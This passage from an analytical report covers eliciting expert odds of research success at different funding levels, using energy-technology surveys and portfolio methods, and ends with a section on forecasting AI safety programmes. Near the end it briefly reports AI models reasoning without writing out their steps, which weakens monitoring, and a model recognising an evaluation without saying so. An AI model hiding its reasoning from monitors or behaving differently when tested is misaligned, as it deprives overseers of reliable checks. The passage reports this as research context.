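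An agency's actual budget will often fall between the budgets in the survey. McJeon and Clarke draw straight lines between the surveyed points, which gives inorganic cells 30% at $60 million. But if a pilot line costs $70 million, the true odds at $60 million might be barely above 17%. The organisers should therefore ask the experts whether there is a minimum useful budget, and ask for the odds at one or more budgets below it and one or more above it.

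Odds at a single budget don't show how much the funding improves them. *Battery technology for electric and hybrid vehicles* (Baker, Chon and Keisler, 2010) reports that US government spending of $150 million a year would give a 66% chance of a battery that costs less than $200 per kilowatt-hour, compared with a baseline of $384, and a 20% chance of one that costs $90 or less. The experts disagreed about whether government funding was needed. It would add six percentage points to the odds of reaching $200 if industry had a 60% chance of doing so by itself, but 56 points if industry had a 10% chance. The lowest budget in any such survey should therefore be zero, or whatever the agency would spend if it turned the programme down.

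### Letting experts choose the budget

Harvard and FEEM mostly asked experts for ranges of future cost instead of odds of success. *Energy technology expert elicitations for policy* describes both protocols. Harvard's experts first estimated costs and performance in 2030 if US public spending stayed at its current level. They then recommended a budget and divided it by placing 100 poker chips on a board whose squares stood for technologies and stages of work, from basic research to full-scale demonstration. They repeated their estimates assuming the government adopted their recommended budget, and then for other budgets up to ten times as large. *Expert Elicitation of Cost, Performance, and RD&D Budgets for Coal Power*, the Harvard study of carbon capture, used this method with 13 specialists and four budgets.

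FEEM specified the budgets itself in its face-to-face interviews: current European spending, 50% more, and double that amount. Like Bistline, its interviewers asked for both costs and probabilities to check whether each expert's answers were consistent.

The poker chips make an expert think about what the money would pay for, and she may judge a programme she has designed more carefully than an abstract sum. But the budgets recommended in the nuclear surveys ranged from 1.5 to 20 times current spending, so two experts answering for "the recommended budget" could be describing programmes of very different sizes. Answers for fixed budgets are easier to compare, and fixed budgets are the better choice for an agency that already knows which amounts it is considering.

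### What doubling a budget does to costs

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. To estimate the elasticity of nuclear costs to research funding, Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, pooled 393 central estimates from 67 experts. Each was an estimate of what it would cost to build a reactor in 2030, excluding interest, under an assumed annual public research budget. The basic equation was

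ln(cost) = constant + β × ln(budget) + adjustments,

where β is the elasticity and the adjustments allow for the type of reactor and the expert's employer and region. The result was −0.084, so a budget 1% larger went with expected costs about 0.08% lower.

Doubling the research budget lowers the expected cost by just under 6% (2 to the power of −0.084 is 0.943). Anadón and colleagues give 8% because they multiplied the elasticity by 100%, a shortcut that is accurate only for small changes. For a reactor that costs $4,900 per kilowatt, close to the average of the experts' central estimates, doubling the budget would save about $280 per kilowatt. A tenfold increase would lower the cost by 18%. Halving the cost would take a budget about 3,700 times as large, far more than the experts considered.

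The elasticity was slightly smaller, at −0.078, when the researchers compared each expert's answers only with that expert's other answers. This comparison is fairer because an expert who recommends a huge budget may also hold unusual views about costs.

The choice of experts had a larger effect than most budget increases. American experts expected costs about a fifth lower than European experts did, a difference that would otherwise take roughly a fourteenfold increase in funding. An agency that changed its panel between surveys could easily mistake the effect of new members for the effect of funding.

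### Lower costs, equally wide ranges

The same study found that the budget had no detectable effect on the width of experts' ranges relative to their central estimates. Nemet and colleagues got the same overall result with a larger pool that covered five technologies. Bigger budgets lowered both the median cost and the 10% figure. The effect on the 10% figure was largest for solar power, weak for biofuels and too uncertain to confirm for carbon capture, which contributed only 18 answers.

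If the relative width of a range stays the same, every figure in it falls by the same percentage. For example, if an expert's 10%, 50% and 90% figures are 4, 6 and 9 cents, a budget that cuts costs by a fifth lowers them to 3.2, 4.8 and 7.2 cents.

Even a small shift in an expert's median estimate can noticeably change the odds of a breakthrough. Say the target is 4 cents, which this expert gives a 10% chance at the current budget, and her uncertainty about cost follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If organic cells responded to funding as nuclear reactors do in these surveys, doubling the budget would lower her median by only 6% but raise the odds of hitting the target to about 14%. A tenfold increase would raise them to about 25%. An agency that looked only at the median might therefore underrate the value of extra funding.

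The finding about widths is an average, and the effect varies by technology and research programme. In the larger pool, high budgets went with ranges about 7% wider for solar power and 13% narrower for biofuels. Nemet and colleagues suggest that solar experts may have thought of more possible technologies when they imagined larger budgets, while biofuel experts may have thought about solving particular bottlenecks. Results from the Harvard and FEEM programmes also differ. When *Energy technology expert elicitations for policy* compared each expert's answers with one another, Harvard's ranges were about 10% narrower at larger budgets. In FEEM's interviews, they were about 20% wider with 50% more money and nearly 40% wider with double. One possible reason is that Harvard's experts were more confident because they were judging programmes they had designed themselves.

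Nemet and colleagues conclude that the case that research will improve technologies by 2030 is much stronger than the case that it will clarify in the meantime which ones are most promising. The survey doesn't support the part about clarifying, because its ranges describe what experts knew on the day they answered. An engineer who is sure that a test in 2027 will settle whether organic cells last in sunlight still has to give a wide range today, because she doesn't know how the test will turn out. The agency has to ask her how much she expects to know after the first few years of work to find out whether funding would bring useful information.

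### Which technology gains most?

Anadon, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Too early to pick winners*, put the results of the three programmes side by side. They covered 114 experts and five technologies: nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture, biofuels and electricity from biomass. They sorted the budgets into low, medium and high, and measured the gain from each step up as

(cost at the lower budget − cost at the higher budget) ÷ cost at the lower budget.

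In the combined results, moving from a low to a medium budget cut the estimated cost by a median of around 20% for every technology except carbon capture, where the median cut was 40%. But a medium budget could be anything from 50% more than the low one to a 16-fold increase, and the UMass budgets were smaller than the others and excluded demonstration plants. The similar percentages therefore do not imply similar value for money.

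The three groups of experts didn't agree on where extra money would help most. Each of the five technologies ranked first or second for at least one group, and only carbon capture did so for two. Biofuels ranked near the top for FEEM's experts but near the bottom for the other two groups. The researchers suggest that American experts may have expected less from extra money because the US government and the oil company BP were already investing heavily in biofuels.

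In most of the Harvard and FEEM studies, disagreement between experts accounted for more than half of the total spread, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. For solar power at high budgets, disagreement accounted for 81% of the spread among Harvard's experts but only 17% among FEEM's.

A later survey, Resources for the Future's *The Value of Advanced Energy Funding*, reports 26 experts' estimates of how much extra US funding from 2022 to 2031 would reduce costs in 2035. On average, they expected reductions of 29% each for advanced geothermal power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, 25% for nuclear power, 16% for energy storage and 9% for gas plants with carbon capture. Carbon capture, which ranked first in the earlier studies, ranked last in this one. This may be partly because the earlier studies looked at coal plants and different budgets, but an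 agency still couldn't use these surveys to choose a winner with much confidence. *Too early to pick winners* recommends spreading the money, though that choice also depends on what each success would be worth.

### Why returns diminish

One common way to spend more is to fund several approaches in parallel. If three ways of sealing organic cells each have an independent 20% chance of making them last, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or 51%, so the chance that at least one works is 49%. The first approach adds 20 percentage points, the second 16 and the third 13. Each additional approach adds less because it only helps if the earlier ones fail.

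But all three seals may rest on the premise that air and moisture, rather than sunlight itself, destroy the cells. Suppose this premise has a 40% chance of being true, and each seal works half the time if it is true and never if it is false. Each seal still has a 20% chance by itself, but the chance of at least one success is now

0.4 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.35.

| Approaches funded | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, if all share the premise |
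|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

If all the seals depend on the same premise, and that premise has a 40% chance of being true, spending more on seals can't raise the odds of success above 40%. The agency would do better to fund an approach that works even if the premise is false. An expert who judges each seal separately won't reveal this limit, so the facilitator should ask what would make all the seals fail together.

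Funders also tend to back the best ideas first. If the three approaches were independent but had odds of 20%, 10% and 5%, the chance of at least one success would be only 32%.

*Too early to pick winners* reports diminishing returns for almost all the technologies. Part of its evidence is a chart that plots the percentage gain per extra dollar against the extra funding, which can exaggerate the pattern. If one technology gains 20% from $50 million and another gains 20% from $5 billion, the second gains a hundredth as much per dollar, even if neither has diminishing returns. The nuclear surveys are better evidence because they compare budgets for the same technology. Compared with low budgets, the budgets that experts recommended were associated with costs about 14% lower, and budgets ten times the recommended level with costs only about 22% lower.

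Returns to funding can rise before they fall, as with the inorganic cells. Extra money may achieve little until there is enough to cover the cost of a pilot line or a key instrument, at which point the odds may jump.

### People, pay and the wish for more money

Extra funding can also raise researchers' pay instead of adding researchers. If the organic-cell budget doubles in a year but few new chemists are available, laboratories will compete for the existing ones and pay will rise. If pay rises 40%, the doubled budget buys only 43% more researcher-years. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government research spending raised scientists' and engineers' pay significantly. He estimated that studies that ignore this may overstate the effect of research funding by 30% to 50%.

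Some of the new recruits will also come from other projects. If they leave a company that was working on the same cells, the public programme grows but the total effort hardly changes. Experts can't easily allow for this when nobody tells them what companies will do. *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions*, by Anadón, Baker and Bosetti, reviewed 31 energy elicitations and found that none asked about different levels of private research spending, largely because the current levels aren't known. An agency could at least ask each expert how many additional researchers she expects the money to pay for, where they would come from and how long they would need to become useful.

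An expert who hopes to receive some of the money has a reason to give low odds for a small budget and high odds for a large one. Doing so exaggerates the effect of funding, even if her estimate for a budget in between is honest.

Harvard and FEEM checked for one form of self-interest by asking experts to rate their own knowledge of each branch of a technology. They found little sign that people recommended more money for the branches they knew best. This suggests that self-interest has little effect on how experts divide a budget, but they might still overstate the need for a bigger one, which would benefit everyone in the field. In the nuclear surveys, even the smallest recommendation was 50% above current spending. The experts may have recommended increases because their field was short of money or because they stood to benefit, and the surveys can't distinguish between the two.

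The agency can reduce the problem by including people who know the science but work in fields that compete for the same funds. It can also ask each expert to name the experiments that only the larger budget would pay for. If an expert can't name any, the agency has little reason to think the extra money would raise the odds.

### The budgets that nobody tries

The agency can choose only one budget, so the outcome can't test the forecasts for the other two. Suppose Eva gives organic cells odds of 5%, 15% and 25% at the three budgets, while Frank gives 14%, 15% and 16%. If the agency chooses the middle budget, both have forecast 15% and will get the same Brier score whether or not the cells succeed. The outcome therefore can't show whether money matters a great deal, as Eva thinks, or hardly at all, as Frank thinks.

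Studying more programmes helps estimate the effect of funding only if their budgets differ for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Agencies usually give more money to work that looks promising, so well-funded programmes would succeed more often even if the money made no difference.

According to the review by Anadón and colleagues, most of the energy elicitations tried to separate the effect of research from other causes of cheaper technology, such as larger factories and lower material prices. The market price in 2030 will reflect all of these causes, so even a cost forecast for the budget that governments actually chose will be hard to score.

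The missing alternative also makes it hard to say how risky a budget increase is. Suppose organic cells are equally likely to cost 8 or 12 cents at a low budget, and equally likely to cost 6 or 10 cents at a medium budget. If the same luck applies at both budgets, the extra money always saves 2 cents. If luck at each budget is independent, the extra money saves 2 cents half the time, saves 6 cents a quarter of the time, and makes the cells 2 cents more expensive the remaining quarter. Both cases fit the same forecasts. *Too early to pick winners* mainly assumed that the same luck applies, and found that its central conclusions also held under the opposite assumption.

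For individual grants, researchers can get much closer to the missing comparison between outcomes with and without funding. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the US Department of Energy's research grants to small companies. Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund them in order until the money runs out. A company just below the cutoff should be much like one just above it, so the difference in their later outcomes is a fair estimate of the grant's effect.

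An early-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and also increased its patents and revenue. Companies that found it hard to raise money elsewhere gained the most. Howell concludes that the grants worked because they paid for prototypes, and probably not because winning one impressed investors. Later grants of about $1 million had much weaker effects, which fits the experts' belief in diminishing returns, although those grants went to companies that had already won a grant.

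Some grants have smaller effects. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found that a standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one more publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that many of the researchers who narrowly missed a grant found money elsewhere.

Neither study measured breakthroughs. They also compared individual companies or researchers, while the agency wants to know whether anybody will reach the target. If a grant helps one company overtake a rival that would have built the same cell a year later, the company gains far more than the field does. Small differences between neighbours on a list also don't show what would happen if the whole budget doubled and pay rose with it.

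Still, an agency could use Howell's comparison to test its experts. Before announcing the awards, it would ask them for each applicant's odds with and without a grant. Later, it would compare the predicted gain with the actual difference between applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. To detect a rise from 10% to 19% by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 190 applicants on each side of the cutoff. Few agencies attempt that many breakthroughs, so the test would have to use milestones, such as whether a prototype cell survives 1,000 hours of light.

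## How can a funder turn the odds into a decision?

The simplest method is expected utility. A funder multiplies the odds of success by its value and subtracts the cost. With the earlier figures of $100 million for success and $15 million for the programme, the engineer's 15% estimate for organic cells gives 0.15 × $100 million − $15 million = $0, so the agency would break even on average.

This calculation also counts successes that would have happened without the agency's money. If the engineer thinks somebody has a 5% chance of reaching the target without it, the programme adds only ten percentage points. That is worth $10 million, so the agency loses $5 million on average. The Federation of American Scientists calls the difference a grant makes its "but for" impact, and suggests asking reviewers for the odds both with and without funding. The federation's formula uses the funded project's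 odds of success, which understates the gain a little, because a rival may still succeed when the project fails.

Other funders may also change their plans in response. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes an AI tool the company built to forecast what different donations would achieve, taking such reactions into account. FutureSearch has used the tool on AI safety proposals and warns that it gives too little weight to red flags that barely affect the forecast outcome.

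### Adding up milestones

A programme can miss its main goal and still produce something useful. For milestones that build on one another, the Federation calculates total expected utility as

Σ (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁) × P(mᵢ), with u₀ = 0,

where uᵢ is the value of reaching milestone i, including the value of all earlier milestones, and P(mᵢ) is the probability of reaching it. Say a durable laboratory cell is worth 10 and a cheap commercial panel is worth 100, and their odds are 60% and 20%. The total is

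(10 − 0) × 0.6 + (100 − 10) × 0.2 = 6 + 18 = 24.

Listing the possible outcomes gives the same answer, 24. There is a 40% chance of nothing, a 40% chance of only the laboratory cell, worth 10, and a 20% chance of the panel, worth 100. The web version that the Federation of American Scientists published in November 2023 has a plus sign where the minus should be, which would raise the total to 28.

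The 20% has to be the panel's estimate at the start, before anyone knows whether the laboratory cell will work. A reviewer who assumes the cell already works would say 33%, and using that figure in the formula gives 36 instead of 24.

The Federation's formula for two independent outcomes is wrong, and the error isn't a misprint. The formula subtracts the value of both outcomes in the case where both happen, so complete success counts for nothing. If each outcome is worth 10 and has even odds, the total expected value should be 5 + 5 = 10, but the formula gives 5.

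### A trial with real reviewers

In autumn 2023 the Federation tested the method with Metaculus, as Wu describes in *Predicting Progress*. The two organizations recruited twenty specialists to review five life-science proposals, each with one milestone the proposers felt confident of achieving and one that was more ambitious. Each specialist reviewed one proposal, assuming it would receive $50 million over five years. For each milestone, they gave the odds of success by the end of 2030 and forecast how a panel would score its scientific and social impact in 2032. The Federation received 19 complete reviews.

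The impact scores ran from 1 to 10, and each extra point meant twice the impact, so a 10 was worth 512 times as much as a 1. An earlier proposal by the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan had used an ordinary scale from 0 to 100. The Federation wanted to distinguish more clearly among the highest-impact projects, because a few projects account for much of science's impact and conventional review scores tend to bunch near the maximum.

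The doubling scale also favours proposals that divide reviewers. If two reviewers both give a 7, the average impact is 128 units. If one gives a 4 and the other a 10, it is (16 + 1,024)/2, or 520. This protects unusual ideas from a single sceptic, but it also lets a single enthusiast get a weak proposal funded. That risk is real because specialists' praise was a less reliable guide than their criticism in the Danish grant study.

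Leaving aside complaints about the proposals themselves, two thirds of the reviewers liked the process or thought it worth pursuing. Their main difficulty was missing information. The proposals and background material totaled only two to four pages and gave few details of methods, so some reviewers felt they were guessing. They also weren't sure what counted as social impact.

Some milestones were worded so loosely that a team could meet them without achieving much. One reviewer complained that this rewards vagueness, and suggested breaking a plan to screen tens of thousands of genes into separate steps, such as building the library of genes and checking that they work.

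Another problem arose with a proposal to study the nervous system of a small worm. The early milestone was a tool for stimulating and recording neurons, and the later one was a model that predicts how the neurons respond. One reviewer gave the model a lower scientific score than the tool, apparently judging the model on its own. The milestone formula would then treat reaching the model as a loss. Wu recommends defining each later milestone to include the earlier ones.

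The pilot had no control group, so it shows that reviewers can complete such a review but not that the review helps funders pick better projects. Wu suggests that government science agencies collect these forecasts alongside their normal reviews and compare the projects they would choose under each method. The agencies would still need to find out what became of the proposals they rejected.

The forecasts remain unchecked. In Metaculus' *Assuming the antibody characterization FRO is funded by 2025, will the milestone*, fourteen people gave a 38% chance of reaching one milestone, testing antibodies for 15,000 human proteins. (An FRO, or focused research organisation, is a non-profit set up to solve one technical problem.) In January 2025 the question was closed but unresolved. In June 2026 Metaculus' *What will be the average impact score, as judged in 2032* still showed only forecasts of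 the same milestone's impact. The Federation doesn't make grants, and if nobody funded a proposal by 2025, the forecasts about that proposal can never be scored.

### Portfolios that survive disagreement

Calculating expected utility requires one set of odds, but experts often give several. Analysts can combine them and calculate a single best portfolio, or mix of projects. Chan and Anadon's *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* did this with American experts' estimates from 2009 to 2011. It concluded that the likely benefits could justify ten times the 2012 research budget for six groups of technologies, although the uncertainty also grew with spending.

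Belief dominance keeps the experts' odds separate. One portfolio dominates another if it is at least as good under every expert's probabilities and better under at least one expert's. The agency discards every dominated portfolio. The table shows the expected net benefit of four solar portfolios, in millions of dollars, according to two experts.

| Portfolio | Sceptic of organic cells | Optimist about organic cells |
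|---|---|---|
| Organic cells only | 0 | 30 |
| Inorganic cells only | 12 | 8 |
| Organic and inorganic | 5 | 20 |
| Third-generation cells only | 6 | 7 |

The agency can drop third-generation cells, because both experts think inorganic cells are better. It needs a further rule to choose among the other three options. Averaging the two experts' estimates favours organic cells, with 15. Guarding against the worst case favours inorganic cells, with at least 8 whichever expert is right. The mixed portfolio never has the highest average, whatever weights the agency gives the experts. But it has the smallest maximum regret, falling at most 10 short of the best choice, compared with 12 for organic cells and 22 for inorganic cells.

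Baker, Bosetti and Salo, in *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, applied belief dominance to the UMass, Harvard and FEEM energy surveys. Each of five technologies could receive one of three budgets, which gave 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios. They used a computer model to estimate how each portfolio would change the cost of limiting global warming to about 2°C, then added the cost of the research.

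Only 13 portfolios remained, and all of them included the high budget for electricity from biomass and at least the medium budget for nuclear power. The surveys supported different budgets for solar power, biofuels and carbon capture. The total cost also varied, from $47 million to $398 million a year. Weighting the three surveys equally led to a $59 million portfolio, and guarding against the worst case led to a $239 million one.

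A choice that appears in every surviving portfolio will stay there even if new evidence rules out some of the experts' views. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend further research only on choices that appear in some surviving portfolios but not others. However, adding another expert's view can overturn a choice that appeared in all of them.

Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023), in *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts*, paired each of the three surveys with three models of the damage from climate change, making nine sets of beliefs. Of the 243 portfolios, 16 survived with a carbon tax starting at $125 a tonne, 37 with a $50 tax and 56 with no climate policy. The number rose because the damage models' estimates differ more when there is more warming. Every portfolio that survived under the $125 tax had high budgets for solar power and electricity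 from biomass. The clearest disagreement was now over nuclear power, where the results usually favoured a high budget under one damage model and a medium one under the other two.

Agreement of this kind protects the agency only against errors that the experts don't share. The energy surveys date from 2008 to 2014, and Kanyako and colleagues note that surveys like these have underestimated progress in solar power and overestimated it in nuclear power. The energy surveys also left out wind power, and including it might have weakened the case for solar.

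### Ranges instead of a single probability

An individual expert may also be unwilling to settle on one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers tools for such cases. It is about AI catastrophes, but the mathematics applies equally to breakthroughs.

Lohn's example is a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, the share among the visible sides. Belief, his term for the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because only one of the six sides is known to have one. Plausibility, the share of sides that the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6.

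An expert can describe her view with three numbers that add up to one: evidence for success, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against. An engineer with 0.15 for, 0.85 against and no ignorance gives organic cells a 15% chance. So does a second engineer with 0.03 for, 0.17 against and 0.80 ignorance, since 0.03/0.20 is also 0.15. Plausibility, which is the evidence for plus the ignorance, is 15% for the first engineer and 83% for the second. The probability alone doesn't show this difference, which is like the one between the red and blue marbles in Ellsberg's urn.

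Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two experts put the evidence for success at 0.15 and 0.20. If the rest of each expert's weight is evidence against success, they agree on success with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on failure with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and conflict on the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting weight and divides by the 0.71 that is left, which gives 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the rest of each expert's weight is ignorance instead, both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

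These rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If both gave low odds mainly because breakthroughs are rare, Dempster's rule counts that rarity twice, which is why its result is lower than either expert's estimate. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and suggests another method for experts who have the same evidence.

The main objection is that the agency must still decide whether to fund the programme, and a range from 3% to 83% doesn't settle that. If the agency acts on the lower figure, it will reject most breakthroughs, because there is seldom much direct evidence for something nobody has done. If it acts on the upper figure, it will fund almost anything nobody has shown to be impossible. It could act on a figure in between, but it would then be choosing a single probability.

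The range does help when all of it falls on one side of the break-even point. If success were worth $2 billion, even a 3% chance would be enough. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and to add two questions about the strength of the evidence for and against. That seems the best use of his method here, because a funder can also learn from the answers whether more research could change the odds.

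### How much precision the decision needs

An error in the odds changes the decision only if it moves a programme across the break-even point or past a competitor. In the Federation's pilot, applying the milestone formula to the reviewers' average scores puts two proposals nearly level, at about 118 and 114. The lower-scoring one had a 36% chance of reaching its ambitious milestone, and raising that to 39% would put it ahead. The top proposal scored about 200, with odds of 80% and 41% for its two milestones, and would still have come first with odds of 50% and 25%.

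A funder can easily misrank two proposals with close totals, but the mistake usually does little harm. If the totals of 118 and 114 are right, backing the weaker proposal loses less than 4% of the value. An agency shouldn't spend months refining the odds to separate them.

The odds matter even less when the values are very far apart. Suppose two programmes cost the same, but one has a 5% chance of producing $10 billion and the other has a 50% chance of producing $100 million. Their expected values are $500 million and $50 million. The second programme would be the better choice only if the first one's odds were below 0.5%, a tenth of the estimate. That would be a much larger error than Open Philanthropy's staff made with events they gave odds of 10% or less, which happened about twice as often as forecast.

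For long shots, though, a tenfold error can be only a few percentage points. Experts on the same panel can differ by more than tenfold, as with the earlier estimates of 1% and 50% for organic cells. The value of success may be just as uncertain. Before the pilot, the Federation asked a small group of academics to score the scientific impact of an average grant from the US National Institutes of Health. The average score was 5.2, give or take 1.5 points, and on the doubling scale 1.5 points is a factor of 2.8. An agency that has already refined its odds may gain more by improving its estimate of the value.

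### Paying for the first milestone

Funding a programme in stages lets the agency stop early. Say the programme with an expected value of 24 costs 20, with 5 for the laboratory cell and 15 for turning it into a commercial panel. If the agency commits all the money at the start, it expects a net gain of 4. If it pays for the second stage only when the laboratory cell works, its expected cost falls to 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 14 and its expected net gain rises to 10. The Federation's formula adds up the benefits of the milestones but leaves out this saving.

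A cheap test can be worth paying for even if its result has no value of its own. The engineer's revised estimates give the sunlight test a 29% chance of a pass and put the odds for organic cells at 40% after a pass and 5% after a failure. Without the test, the agency roughly breaks even. With it, the agency continues only after a pass and then expects to gain 40 − 15 = $25 million. The test is therefore worth about 0.29 × 25, or $7 million, before subtracting its cost.

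The agency could instead hire another panel to refine the estimate. If the panel is equally likely to move the odds to 12% or 18%, its advice is worth $1.5 million, because the agency would refuse at 12% and gain nothing, but would expect to gain $3 million at 18%. The panel can only pool what people already know, while the test could reveal something nobody knows yet. If the test costs $1 million, it is a better buy than even a free panel.

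The advantage depends on the wording of the milestone. If a loophole let the team pass 60% of the time, and the extra passes were no evidence in the cells' favor, the odds after a pass would be only 22%. The test would then be worth about $4 million.

A test is also worth little if the agency would do the same thing whatever the result. If success were worth $2 billion, the agency should continue even after a failed test, because a 5% chance of success would still be worth $100 million, so waiting for the test would only delay the programme. Refining the estimate makes more sense than testing when the only informative test costs nearly as much as the full programme, or when the experts disagree because some of them haven't seen the existing evidence.

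## How reliable are such estimates for AI safety research programmes?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers did not intend. Funders can find plenty of expert opinion, but almost none of it is about the odds that a safety programme will succeed.

### What surveys have asked specialists

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical AI safety and security research into 105 areas and asked specialists to rate the ones they knew. They invited 515 people, many of whom had written key papers in those areas, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents scored their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. An area's "importance" was its average score for the statement that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more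 than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Its "tractability" was its average score for the statement that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

The table shows six of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
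|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing models for dangerous abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
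| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Evaluation and monitoring were rated highest, and the mathematical theory of deep learning was rated lowest. The exact order means little, because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who judged the importance of the top area had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", that area would have dropped to sixth. The high rating for monitoring AI agents is more reliable, because nine people rated it and largely agreed.

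They agreed much less about feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. They disagreed more about only one other area. The published figures imply that, of the seven people who judged its importance, at least one strongly agreed that it was important and at least one strongly disagreed.

Specialists rated importance as if somebody had already solved the problem, and tractability by the progress they expected from $10 million, so neither rating is a probability of success. A specialist who is sure that the money would bring a useful partial advance should rate tractability 5 even if she sees only a 1% chance of a full solution. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that areas with high importance and low tractability, such as controlling access to models, need larger and longer programmes, but their survey asked only about the $10 million budget.

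In a February 2026 survey of 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the median estimate of the chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Only 15% included technical safety research among the fields that most needed significantly more resources. Some may have left it out because they thought it already had enough money, and others because they expected it to fail, but the survey doesn't show which. The respondents were also a selected group, since people who doubt that AI is dangerous seldom attend such a summit.

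The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project planned a fuller elicitation of expert judgments. Its members mapped the main disagreements about AI risk as a network of linked claims, to which experts could eventually attach probabilities. Specialists often use the field's terms to mean different things, so before asking for numbers, the project would ask each expert to sort cards bearing those terms into piles and explain the choices. When the members published the plan, they had tried the exercise only among themselves.

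*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the risk of an AI catastrophe into four probabilities and reports no known expert elicitation of any of them. No published study appears to have asked specialists how likely a defined safety programme is to succeed, whether at one budget or several. The closest work is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a mathematical model of how AI companies should divide their resources. It starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, one forecaster's figure for a period with almost no safety effort, and assumes that a 12-month pause would lower it to 40%. These odds cover two levels of effort, but they describe the whole field rather than a single programme, and they didn't come from a structured elicitation.

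### Why a safety programme is harder to forecast than a solar cell

Safety research has no agreed test of success comparable to whether organic cells reach four cents per kilowatt-hour, so a forecaster asked for the odds of "solving" safety would first have to decide what that means. Davis reports in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* that Anthropic has adopted the title's words as an objective, but she also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there, as saying that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Good behaviour alone would not show that a new method had worked, because the model might have caused no harm without it.

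A safety method that works today may also stop working as AI models become more capable, whereas a solar cell will face the same sunlight in 2035. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests also become less reliable if a model can recognise them, a problem that does not arise with solar cells. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it had recognised an evaluation, though its output never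 mentioned one.

The solar agency chose 2035 as its deadline. A safety method has to be ready before the models that need it, and nobody knows when those will arrive. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Suppose a programme has a 30% chance of working within two years and a 50% chance within five, and the dangerous models are equally likely to arrive after two years or after five. The odds that the method is ready in time are

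0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 40%.

An expert who gives a single figure, such as 40%, has combined a forecast about safety research with one about AI progress, and the funder should ask for each separately. Companies can also move the deadline. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, and moved more than 100 additional employees to that work.

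Faster AI progress shortens the time available for safety research, but it can also speed up that research, because AI now does some of it. If help from AI raised the two-year odds in the fast case from 30% to 45%, the overall odds would rise from 40% to about 48%. Forecasters have underestimated AI on mathematics and test scores, where a computer or a marking scheme could check the answers. Safety research often lacks such a check, so AI may help it less.

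Finally, as with solar cells, the people who know most about a safety method are often its developers, but the safety field is much smaller. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on taking neural networks apart to see how they function. A funder would struggle to find a panel of specialists who neither do this work nor compete with it for money. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues was anonymous, so they couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own areas. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, which could reflect real opportunities or loyalty to their own work. However, respondents didn't rate every area highly, as the scores for deep learning theory show.

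### The case of interpretability

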